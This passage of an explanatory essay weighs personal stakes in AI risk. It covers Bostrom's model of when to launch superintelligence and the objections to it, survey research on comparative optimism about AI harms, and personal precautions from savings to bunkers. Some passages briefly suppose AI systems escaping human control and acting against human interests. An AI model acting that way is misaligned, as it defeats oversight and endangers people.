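The prospect of a longer life is a stronger reason to accept AI risk than the prospect of more money, because each extra dollar adds less value than the last, and this decline is much slower for extra years of life. Jones reports the surprising result, from his earlier work on AI and growth, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

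### The case for taking the risk

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is well known for warning about human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. In this paper he considers only people alive now, and asks when launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give them the longest and best lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone alive will die within decades if nothing changes, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

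In his simplest case, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

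(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom later warned, in an online discussion of the paper, that it would be highly misleading to say this makes a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation only gives the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under his assumptions. It leaves out who gains and who loses, for example, and values the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

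### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that safety work reduces the risk by a proportion g each year, so that after t years it has fallen from p to P = p × (1 − g)^t. Bostrom compares this benefit with the deaths that occur while people wait. Let

- m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%;
- m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%;
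- λ = −ln(1 − g), which expresses safety progress as a continuous rate. If g is 10%, λ is about 0.105.

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of λP. Meanwhile people die at a rate of m₀, which costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m₀(1 − P). From this cost one can subtract m₁, because people who wait also live through the time they spend waiting. They should wait as long as

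λP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

and launch once the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, P*, the risk below which people should launch, is about 19%. People who start with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, those at 20% should wait eight months, and those below 19% should launch immediately. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at any risk below 69%, because most of them would die before safety work achieved much.

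Discounting makes launching less attractive, because the possible catastrophe comes at the moment of launch while the reward is spread over centuries. With a yearly pure time preference of ρ, the threshold becomes

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + λ)

If people must launch now or never, the highest risk they should accept falls from 97% without discounting to about 44% when they discount at 3% a year. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the improvement to begin soon.

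Bostrom also allows for people valuing each added year less than the one before. He suggests that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. He uses a mild curvature of 0.26, on a scale like θ, taken from research on how people value length of life. In the now-or-never case without discounting, this curvature lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%, while a curvature of 0.8 would lower it to about 51%.

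The table collects results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. Each column adds an assumption to the previous one.

| Safety progress each year | Length of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And diminishing value of added years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | wait 29 years | launch now | wait 4.4 years |
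| 10% | wait 9.4 years | wait 11.3 years | wait 6.7 years | wait 8.4 years |
| 50% | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.2 years | wait 3.6 years |
| 90% | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.5 years | wait 1.6 years |

The best delay before launch is fairly stable across different assumptions if safety work is quick. But when safety work is slow, seemingly modest assumptions about discounting or quality of life can change the best choice from launching now to waiting decades or never launching.

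Self-interested people of different ages should also disagree about how long to wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50%, 10% safety progress a year and no discounting, the formula implies a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Old people might accept a longer wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might accept a shorter one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

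In a more elaborate version, safety progress speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows as the easiest problems run out. Pausing when the system is ready achieves more than pausing for the same length of time earlier, and the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In some versions, it is worth developing the system faster to reach this stage sooner. Safety tests can further improve the decision about when to launch if people are prepared to launch after good results and wait after bad ones.

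Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation. A badly designed pause could, for example, push development into secret programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He also notes that hyperbolic discounting could lead people to postpone a launch indefinitely, much as it can lead them to keep postponing a safety measure.

### Objections to the bargain

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström first objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this openly and says an analysis that includes them would have to come later. Häggström finds this evasive, because he expects policymakers to take the results as advice, while Bostrom could always reply that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

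Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion. He said a view that counts only existing people could be one part of a more complex view and was worth examining separately, though he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist in the far future. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years.

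Even a little concern for future generations would lead people to wait much longer before launching AI. One critic proposed a test in which people would accept a life expectancy 10% below the selfish maximum for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety progress lowers it by 5% a year, purely selfish people should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32% and their life expectancy would be 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that would let them wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%, or half as high.

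Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but the objection is serious, because a theory of self-interest that overrides what people want for themselves is paternalistic. Critics in the online discussion mentioned other wishes that years of life don't capture, such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom pointed to his discussion of family ties and said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis that includes future generations.

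Häggström's remaining objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and even he thinks that may be too much to ask. A calculation of what would benefit the average person can't settle who has the right to decide, particularly when the formula's results differ so much between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

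Another critic compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and let the rest live 1,400 years. Both give the average person the same life expectancy, and most people would find the plan monstrous. The launch seems even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would create extreme inequality. These replies may explain why the plan seems worse than the launch, but they don't show that the launch is acceptable.

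Some critics doubted that everyone would receive the longer life. In the simplest case, launching would still raise a person's life expectancy if they had only a 10% chance of receiving it and otherwise lived for 40 more years, as long as the risk of death from launching was below 77%. Outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, are a more serious problem because Bostrom's basic formula treats losing all of one's remaining years as the worst possible outcome.

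### Why the two calculations differ

Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. Bostrom asks when they should launch it, and in his model safety improves with time, not with money. Their answers are sometimes compatible, because spending money on safety doesn't make anyone wait for a cure. At a 1% risk, for example, Bostrom's basic formula favours an immediate launch unless safety work would cut the risk by more than about 91% a year, while Jones's best estimate is that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety in the years before the danger arrives.

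The prospect of a very long life also gives selfish people a stronger reason to pay for safety. If they have 40 years left to live, each percentage point of extinction risk lowers their life expectancy by about five months. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, each point lowers it by 14 years.

The size of the gain from AI affects the two approaches differently. Jones bases his main estimate on the value of life today and calls this conservative, because AI could make future life more valuable. Bostrom's case for launching early depends on AI giving people centuries of extra life. If it gave them only 20 more years, people facing a 50% risk and safety progress of 10% a year should wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, again without discounting.

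The best delay also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. In Bostrom's main models, people keep dying at today's rate during the delay. But if medicine without superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay in the same example would be about 24 years. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

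Both calculations also depend on how quickly safety work lowers the risk, which nobody knows. In Jones's model, a person should spend nothing if the work achieves almost nothing, but spending becomes worthwhile if the work is more effective. In Bostrom's model, people should either launch despite a high risk or never launch if the work achieves almost nothing, and more effective work lowers the risk at which they should launch.

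A self-interested person can therefore justify spending nothing on prevention if they think the risk is tiny or safety work is useless, and can justify accepting a large risk if they expect AI to greatly extend their life. But on Jones's figures, a tax of several percent of income to fund safety work would benefit someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction within 20 years, expects the spending to work moderately well and doesn't expect AI to greatly extend their life.

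## Expecting AI to harm others more than oneself

In the worked case, cutting expected personal exposure from 50% to 10% lowered the payment from $2,770 to about $550. A low estimate of one's own exposure may be accurate, or it may come from a common tendency to think misfortune happens to other people.

People tend to judge their own risk to be lower than that of similar people, which psychologists call comparative optimism. Much of the research goes back to *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Weinstein, 1980), which asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall, the students rated their own chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) reviews later studies that found the same pattern for car accidents,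 divorce, alcoholism, cancer and many other misfortunes. The review avoids Weinstein's term "unrealistic optimism" because it implies that people are wrong about themselves, when they may instead be wrong about others.

Researchers can measure comparative optimism directly, by asking people one question about whether they are more, equally or less likely than their peers to experience something. They can also measure it indirectly, by asking people to rate their own risk and their peers' risk separately and subtracting one from the other. *Association between unrealistic comparative optimism and self‐management*, a study of people with diabetes, applies this distinction to health risks.

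People asked directly how they compare with others tend to think about themselves and forget the comparison. In one study that Shepperd and colleagues describe, students rated how content they were compared with the average student, then separately rated their own contentment and the average student's. Their comparative ratings closely followed their ratings of their own contentment but not their ratings of the average student's.

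When people compare their own risk with other people's, they tend to think mainly about their own. This makes them optimistic about rare misfortunes, because they notice that their own chance is low and overlook that everyone else's is low too. According to *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, it also makes them pessimistic about common misfortunes. When asked directly, a person might therefore say they are safer than average from an AI disaster they consider very unlikely, and more likely than average to come across AI-made fake videos, without having any real opinion about other people's chances.

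### Concern for society and concern for oneself

The simplest AI surveys ask people how worried they are about themselves and about society. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes one that the website Clearer Thinking ran with 403 people in the United States in October 2025. Of these, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on their own lives, and 55% did so for its effects on society. In their individual answers, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, 2.4% were more concerned about themselves, and 54% were equally concerned about both. The average gap was about half a point on the answer scale.

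That imbalance isn't evidence of comparative optimism, because a society contains many people whom AI could harm. If ten workers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their job to AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In a country with 10 million such workers, about a million would lose their jobs. A worker who knew these odds could reasonably worry more about the country than about themselves while believing that their own risk was average.

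The model leads to the same conclusion. A question about society roughly measures p, while a question about oneself roughly measures p × e, where e is personal exposure, and p × e can't be larger than p. Comparative optimism would mean that people put their own e below that of similar people, but the Clearer Thinking survey didn't ask about them.

The 54% who were equally concerned may be harder to explain. Some may have thought both questions were about harm to one person, and the scale was too coarse to register small differences. Others may have been thinking of harms that reach everyone. Citizens have little hope of escaping a surveillance state, for example, and participants rated authoritarian control among their top three of 16 specific concerns. The other two were misinformation and scams, and all three ranked ahead of job losses.

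### When most people are right to feel safer than average

Even when a survey does ask about similar people, most of them can truthfully say that they are at below-average risk. Suppose that AI threatens ten workers very unequally. Nine of them have a 1% chance of losing their job, and the tenth has a 91% chance. Their average risk is

(9 × 1% + 91%)/10 = 10%

so nine of the ten are below average.

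They can't be below the median, which is the middle value when a group's values are put in order. The median here is 1%, and none of the ten has a lower risk than that. At most half of any group can be below its median. If most workers say they are at less risk than the median worker, some of them must be wrong, but most could be right in saying they are at less risk than average.

Unequal risk can also mislead researchers who use the direct method. Suppose that the ten workers answer truthfully on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The nine choose −2 and the tenth chooses +3, which gives an average of −1.5. A researcher who expects accurate answers to average zero would wrongly conclude that the group is optimistic. The average is negative because the scale stops at +3 and cannot show how far above average the tenth worker's risk is.

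Separate ratings from 0 to 100 avoid this problem. The nine put themselves 9 points below the average of 10, the tenth goes 81 points above it, and the differences add up to zero. If the tenth worker also claimed a risk of 1%, the ten would on average rate themselves 9 points too low. That would be an error, but the ratings alone wouldn't show who had made it. As *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains, Weinstein designed his method to detect optimism in groups, because any individual may have good reason to think they are at lower risk than others.

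How many people can be right to expect less risk than average depends on the type of harm. Extinction would kill everyone, and a failed power grid would affect almost everyone who relied on it, but job losses could be much more uneven. SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastapi AI* ("It's not me that AI will replace"), a Polish survey report, cites a government-backed estimate that generative AI could affect about 30% of workers in Poland. If the other 70% faced no risk, they would all be right to think their risk was below average.

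### A small gap in Poland

The survey in that report is closer to a test of comparative optimism than Clearer Thinking's. In September and October 2025, SWPS University questioned 1,029 Poles online. The sample matched the population by sex, age, education and place of residence. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that AI would negatively affect someone's working or private life "in the coming months or years". They did this for themselves or those closest to them, the average person in their town, the average citizen of their country and the average person in the world.

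Respondents rated the risk to the average person in their town 1.20 points higher than the risk to themselves and those close to them. The gap was 2.44 points for the average citizen and 3.72 points for the average person in the world. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, but they are small. Women's ratings were 4.87 points higher than men's across the four questions, a larger difference than any of these gaps. An English-language news report, Poland Insight's *AI Won’t Replace Me*, calls the pattern clear and consistent but does not mention how small it is.

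The gap between oneself and the average citizen does look like an error, because unequal exposure can't explain it. In a representative sample, people's own risks should average out to the average citizen's risk, even if a few people bear most of it. If respondents took "average citizen" to mean someone in the middle, unequal exposure should have produced the opposite gap. Among the ten workers, for example, the average risk is 10%, but the middle worker's risk is only 1%.

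The wording should have had a similar effect, because the question about oneself also included family and friends. If a respondent has five close relatives and friends, and all six people have an independent 10% risk, the chance that AI harms at least one of them is 47%, compared with 10% for a single average citizen. Probably few respondents took the question so literally, but any who did should have given a higher number for their own circle than for a stranger.

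The order of the questions may have contributed to the gaps. SWPS University lists them from nearest to farthest, and respondents who saw them in that order may have felt their answers should change with each step. The gap between oneself and the average person in the world is also harder to call an error, since Poles may really be at less risk than people elsewhere.

Average gaps of this size would hardly affect what people are willing to pay. If someone puts the average citizen's risk at 40 and their own 2.44 points lower, their own estimate is about 6% lower than it would be without the gap. In the worked case, a 6% reduction lowers the payment from $2,770 to about $2,600. Some respondents may have had gaps much larger than the average, and people might answer differently about harms decades away.

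### Workers and their own jobs

Job loss is the AI harm for which people can most easily compare their own risk with that of others. CIJ Europe's *One-third of Poles unsure if AI poses a job threat, survey finds* (2024) describes a survey of Polish workers by Personnel Service, a staffing firm. Only 3% feared losing their job entirely to AI, and 16% expected it to take over some of their duties. Yet 12% thought that AI could replace more than a third of all jobs in Poland. Apparently 17% chose 11–20% of jobs and another 17% chose 21–30%, since only that reading makes the answers add up to about 100%. A further 22% said less than 10%, and a third couldn't say. Even using the lowest value in each range, those who gave an estimate thought on average that AI could replace about 14% of jobs.

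The 3% and the 14% can be consistent. A worker who thinks that AI will take one job in seven, and that their own job is at average risk, would put their chance of losing it at 14% and might not describe that as a fear. Employers may also keep people in jobs that AI could do. A better survey would ask workers for their chance of losing their own job by a certain date, and for the share of all jobs that will disappear by then. If a representative group of workers answered accurately, the two figures would match on average.

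People express much more concern when the wording is milder. In spring 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including Poland, about generative AI and their job security. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, about a third saw it as an opportunity, a third as a threat and a third as both. In the UK, 58% of people who identified as working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who identified as middle or upper class. Better-off people were thus more likely to feel safe, rightly or not. These answers concern only people's own prospects, so they don't measure comparative optimism.

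*Other People's Problems*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes two surveys with a more suitable comparison. In one, people in the music industry compare AI's threat to their own jobs with its threat to others' jobs in the creative industry. In the other, undergraduates compare the threat to their own academic skills with the threat to other students' skills. The researchers predicted that both groups would see less risk to themselves than to others, which they tentatively call "comparative AI optimism". They were still collecting data when they wrote the abstract, which reports preliminary support for the prediction but no numbers.

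### Why people rate others' risk higher

Shepperd and colleagues conclude that comparative optimism about misfortunes comes mainly from overestimating other people's risk rather than underestimating one's own. If everyone has a 10% risk, and someone puts their own at 9% and other people's at 20%, the mistake about others accounts for 10 of the 11 points between the two estimates. A purely self-interested person would base what they pay to reduce the risk only on the 9%, so correcting their estimate for others would remove most of the gap without changing the payment.

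People seem to have some idea of their own risk. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants read figures for the average person's risk of various misfortunes that were either accurate, 50% too low or 50% too high. Those who read the low figures lowered their estimates of their own risk, but not as far as the false average, so they no longer considered themselves safer than others.

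People overestimate others' risk partly because they picture a typical victim, as Weinstein suggested. When they estimate the average driver's risk of an accident, they may think of a reckless driver. In another experiment, participants chose a friend and compared their own risk of a misfortune, such as a heart attack or a drinking problem, with that friend's. They chose a different friend for each misfortune, usually one who was vulnerable to it. Someone estimating the average worker's risk from AI might similarly picture a translator or a call-centre agent.

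People may also judge others to be at greater risk the more socially distant those others feel. In one experiment, students rated the typical student at their own university as being at greater risk than themselves, but only if they did so before rating students at another university. After thinking about the other university, they apparently felt closer to students at their own. This fits the Polish results, in which the gap widened with distance. It is also another reason to worry about the order of the Polish questions, since respondents who went from near to far would have rated people in their own town before any more distant group.

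Another possible cause is a sense of control. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, about 8,700 people compared themselves with others on their risk of catching Covid-19 and on how severe it would be. They thought people could control infection much better than severity, and they were also more optimistic about infection, but perceived control explained only part of this difference in optimism. Shepperd and colleagues are more sceptical, because direct tests have failed to show that an exaggerated sense of control causes comparative optimism. In one test, participants exaggerated their control and were optimistic about their risks, but those who exaggerated most weren't the most optimistic.

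Control could still matter for systemic AI harms because people have so little of it. The psychologist Doliński and colleagues observed in the 1980s that earlier research had dealt with misfortunes that strike people individually, such as heart attacks and traffic accidents. Unlike a driver who can slow down to avoid an accident, a worker can't decide whether a whole industry automates. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a major review that found less comparative optimism when people have no control over an event, have experienced it before, compare themselves with someone close or will soon get feedback. Lack of control should therefore reduce comparative optimism about long-run AI risks, but lack of experience and the long wait for feedback should increase it.

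People who expect their savings or skills to protect them may also report a low personal risk. The Polish question about negative effects on someone's life doesn't separate this expected protection (s) from expected exposure (e).

People may also be comparatively optimistic because it is comforting. If so, they should be most optimistic about the misfortunes they most want to avoid. Shepperd and colleagues cite some evidence for this, such as a study in which students who considered divorce especially unpleasant thought their own marriage was less likely to end in one. But *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports no overall link between an event's desirability and how people rated their chances relative to others. The link was positive for some people and negative for others. People may also keep pessimism to themselves, since experiments suggest that others are less accepting of someone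 who claims to be at above-average risk.

Another possible explanation is that people know their own jobs better than other people's. A teacher knows how much of the day goes on settling arguments between children, but may think an accountant only does sums. If this were the main cause, the gap should differ between people with and without a job. SWPS University found no evidence of a difference between the 533 respondents in work, the 298 on pensions and the smaller groups of students and people out of work. But the gaps were so small that a difference would be hard to detect, and pensioners could still expect AI to affect their private lives. The surveys in *Other People's Problems* could help test this explanation, because musicians know almost as much about a fellow musician's work as about their own. If they still think they are safer than colleagues who do the same work, knowledge of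 the job can't be the main reason.

Knowledge of AI might matter too. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 possible developments, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the risk to themselves at 19.3 on average, and the public rated it at 34.7. The experts also thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. However, gender might explain part of the difference, since only 21% of the experts were women, compared with 52% of the public, and in Poland women saw more risk from AI than men did. Among Clearer Thinking's participants, self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict how concerned they were overall.

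Brauner and colleagues' results don't show whether either group felt safer than other people. They asked about risk to society, but excluded those answers from the analysis because they correlated so closely with the answers about personal risk. People who saw a development as dangerous for society tended to see it as dangerous for themselves too. There could still be a gap between the two, because the ratings would correlate perfectly even if everyone rated the risk to society exactly 20 points higher than the risk to themselves.

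### Denial and resignation

Someone in denial about a risk goes further than a comparative optimist, by refusing to recognise the danger or explaining it away. *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) describes three forms of denial drawn from earlier research. People may blame a stigmatised group, trust in their own special ability to manage the danger, or compare it with risks that seem greater or more acceptable. Trust in one's own ability resembles comparative optimism, but someone who compares the danger with other risks may think that everyone is safe.

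Meier and colleagues interviewed 13 people, selected for convenience. Each participant read about one of three imaginary crises: a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout caused by an AI system. Most of the evidence pointed to reluctant acceptance rather than the denial the researchers had expected, although some participants expressed confidence that their own jobs were secure. Participants acknowledged threats to jobs and privacy but felt unable to do anything about them, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?" Even before reading about a crisis, they agreed that AI poses significant privacy risks (an average of 7.9 out of 10) and that companies need stricter rules (8.3).

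A resigned person believes that AI is dangerous but doubts that anything they do will help, so more proof of the danger would make no difference. Meier and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and 13 interviews can't establish how common either attitude is or whether a participant's confidence was misplaced. One participant said that AI would mainly benefit their work and was not a significant risk. Meier and colleagues classify this as optimism bias, but the participant may have judged their own job correctly.

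## How far a person can protect themselves from AI harms

A worker may be unafraid of AI because they think it will never do their job, which is low expected exposure (e), or because they think it will but expect to find other work, which is a high shielding expectation (s). Polls about jobs rarely separate the two. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70% of Americans think AI will probably reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it could make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, thinks people are reluctant to picture themselves losing out. However, some of the unconcerned workers may have pictured it and decided they would manage.

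A person may be willing to pay less to prevent AI harms because they don't expect to be affected, or because they think they could protect themselves. Someone who thinks their occupation is safe should offer more on learning that companies are automating it. A person who already expects automation, but plans to live on savings or retrain, would have to learn that their savings won't last or that other people are training for the same new job before offering more.

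Protection motivation theory separates people's judgement of a threat from their judgement of whether they can cope with it. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) applies the theory to hurricane preparation. People first estimate how severe the threat would be and how vulnerable they are. They then estimate whether a protective action works, whether they could carry it out, and what they would have to spend or give up to do so. The theory explains private precautions, so it doesn't directly predict whether people who expect to cope will support public measures. It does suggest that the resigned participants in Meier and colleagues' interviews saw no point in making an effort because people seldom attempt protection they think is beyond them.

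### Lowering the chance or the loss

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, call a precaution self-protection if it lowers the chance of a loss and self-insurance if it lowers the size of the loss. Careful wiring is self-protection against a house fire, and a sprinkler is self-insurance. A worker worried about AI could self-protect by moving into an occupation that machines are unlikely to take over, or self-insure by building up a sideline that would replace some of their lost pay.

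Precautions that lower the chance of harm and precautions that reduce the loss both fit the willingness-to-pay formula if e is read as the chance that the harm would reach a person who took no precautions. Either kind then raises s. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $10,000. Either a career change that halves the chance or a sideline that halves the loss would reduce this to $5,000, so s is 0.5 in each case. But if the harm occurs, the person would lose the full $100,000 after the career change and $50,000 with the sideline. The sideline is therefore better for anyone whom the larger loss would bankrupt.

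Market insurance is poorly suited to systemic harms because insurers pay claims out of customers' premiums and rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. If AI eliminated a third of all jobs within a year or two, a company that insured wages would face claims from about a third of its customers and would probably fail unless a government rescued it.

Money also cannot make up for some losses. The economists Cook and Graham note that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods with a proper market value, and that there was no similar theory for unique or irreplaceable ones. Human control over AI is about as irreplaceable as anything could be. Savings would do little to make up for losing it, so people can only try to make the loss less likely.

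### What each precaution covers

The table applies this to the three example harms. Its entries are judgements about how each precaution would work, since nobody has tested the precautions against these harms.

| Precaution | Lasting loss of work | Failed infrastructure | Loss of control over AI | If everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for fakes and scams | no | no | no | works better |
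| Retraining | while the skill is scarce | no | no | works worse |
| Saving | for a few years | only in cash | no | still works for short gaps |
| Shares in AI companies | if the holding is large | no | no | shares cost more |
| Household supplies | no | for days | no | works better if people buy gradually |
| Moving abroad | hardly | if the failure is local | no | places run out |
| A shelter | no | for months, perhaps longer | very doubtful | places run out |

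Most people can learn to check for fakes and scams, and doing so takes mainly time. It protects them from harms aimed at them directly, such as a cloned voice asking for money, and each additional careful person makes fraud less profitable. It doesn't protect them from systemic harms, because someone who recognises every fake video still lives under the government that less careful voters elect.

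Retraining costs much more. Besides paying fees, people lose some or all of their pay while they study, which favours those with savings or a working partner. Whether retraining leads to a job also depends on how many others retrain. Suppose AI displaces 20,000 office workers in a region that needs 1,000 new electricians. If 500 of them retrain, they can all find work, but if 10,000 do, nine in ten won't find work as electricians, and the competition will probably lower the pay of those who do.

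A scarce skill protects a worker only while it stays scarce, and AI that learns the skill can end the scarcity as easily as other workers who learn it. If AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, a two-year course leading to another desk job is unlikely to pay for itself.

People can save without predicting which skills will last, but saving takes a long time. A household that spends $40,000 a year and saves $6,000 needs nearly seven years to put aside one year's spending, which would cover a gap between jobs. Someone who loses work for good at 45, with no pension until 67, would need to cover 22 years of spending, or $880,000 before interest.

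Shares in AI companies could narrow this gap, because they might rise in value when wages fall. But most people own too few shares of any kind for this to replace a wage. Even if a $20,000 holding grew tenfold, the same household could live on it for only five years. The shares may also rise less than that, since the companies that displace the most workers won't necessarily make the largest profits, and heavy demand for the shares would raise their price before the gains arrived. Wide ownership would spread the gains, but workers with little to invest would gain less from it.

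Savings and shares are claims on other people, and they depend on working banks, courts and stock exchanges. When a payment network fails, even a rich person can spend only the cash they have on hand.

### Water, food and a place to go

The cheapest way to protect against a short failure of infrastructure is to store supplies at home. In October 2026 the UK government launched the "Be Ready" campaign, which advised households to prepare for three days without essential services and named cyber attacks as a possible cause. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026), the checklist includes nine litres of drinking water per person, food that needs no cooking, cash and a radio. The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026) lists AI among the threats facing the country,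 along with drought and hostile activity by Russia and Iran.

These supplies also protect other people. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that households able to prepare would ease pressure on the emergency services, which could then concentrate on people who need more help. The benefit depends on households not all shopping in the same week. Ministers wanted to avoid the panic buying of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the guidance suggests adding items gradually during routine shopping. Even a well-stocked household depends on public services, since the supplies are meant to last three days, until the service returns or help arrives.

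Some wealthy people have planned for much longer disruptions. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the journalist Evan Osnos describes his reporting for a 2017 *New Yorker* article. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had eye surgery so he wouldn't depend on glasses after a collapse, and kept food, guns and motorcycles. A former Facebook employee bought five acres on an island and equipped the land with generators and solar panels. Osnos spent a night in a former missile silo in Kansas, where a developer was selling underground flats for about $3 million each. The silo could support 75 people, and the developer said he had sold every flat but his own.

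Newer shelters can cost even more. The Brazilian news report *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (Exame, 2026) describes one company whose models range from €7.5 million to $40 million. Another company plans an underground club for 625 members at a total cost of $300 million, or about $480,000 per member. A South Dakota site that Exame calls the world's largest bunker community has 575 units for 10 to 24 people each, so it would hold fewer than 14,000 people even when full.

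New Zealand is the best-known destination for people who would rather move abroad. DW's *New Zealand* (2021) reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page obtained residency there. The investor Peter Thiel has been a citizen since 2011, but in 2022 local authorities refused him permission to build a partly buried property because it would spoil a protected landscape. Moving may help with a blackout or riots in one country, but it would help much less if AI lowered wages everywhere. New Zealand also could not admit everyone who might want to come.

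It is hard to tell how much of this has to do with AI. Osnos's interviewees talked about pandemics, earthquakes and political breakdown. When AI came up, they worried that people who had lost their jobs would turn on those responsible for the technology. In a profile quoted by SFist (2016), Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said "I prep for survival" and mentioned a lethal synthetic virus. According to BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, Mark Zuckerberg denies that the space under his Hawaiian estate is a doomsday bunker and calls it "just like a little shelter". LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some form of "apocalypse insurance", a category that includes ordinary houses abroad.

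The clearest link to AI comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to a book by journalist Karen Hao. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that he expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant to protect them from people fighting over AI, which is a different danger from AI that nobody can control.

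Shelters also leave their owners dependent on whoever guards them. A billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC that in a real emergency the security team would kill their boss and take the bunker. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* recounts how a group of very wealthy men asked the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff where to build their bunkers. He told them that treating their guards as friends now would make the guards loyal later, and the men rolled their eyes. In a Bulgarian news report, Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите* ("The survival of the richest"), he adds that a person's neighbours also need to be able to survive, or they will break into the bunker.

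Loss of control over AI is the hardest of the three harms to escape. The developer of the Kansas silo says it could run indefinitely on wind and geothermal power and produce its own vegetables and fish. That might be enough to wait out a period of disorder, but not to hide for decades from systems that act against human interests and can search for survivors. Someone who expects to avoid most of the harm from AI on their own is probably thinking of losing a job or a short blackout.

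### What people think they could do

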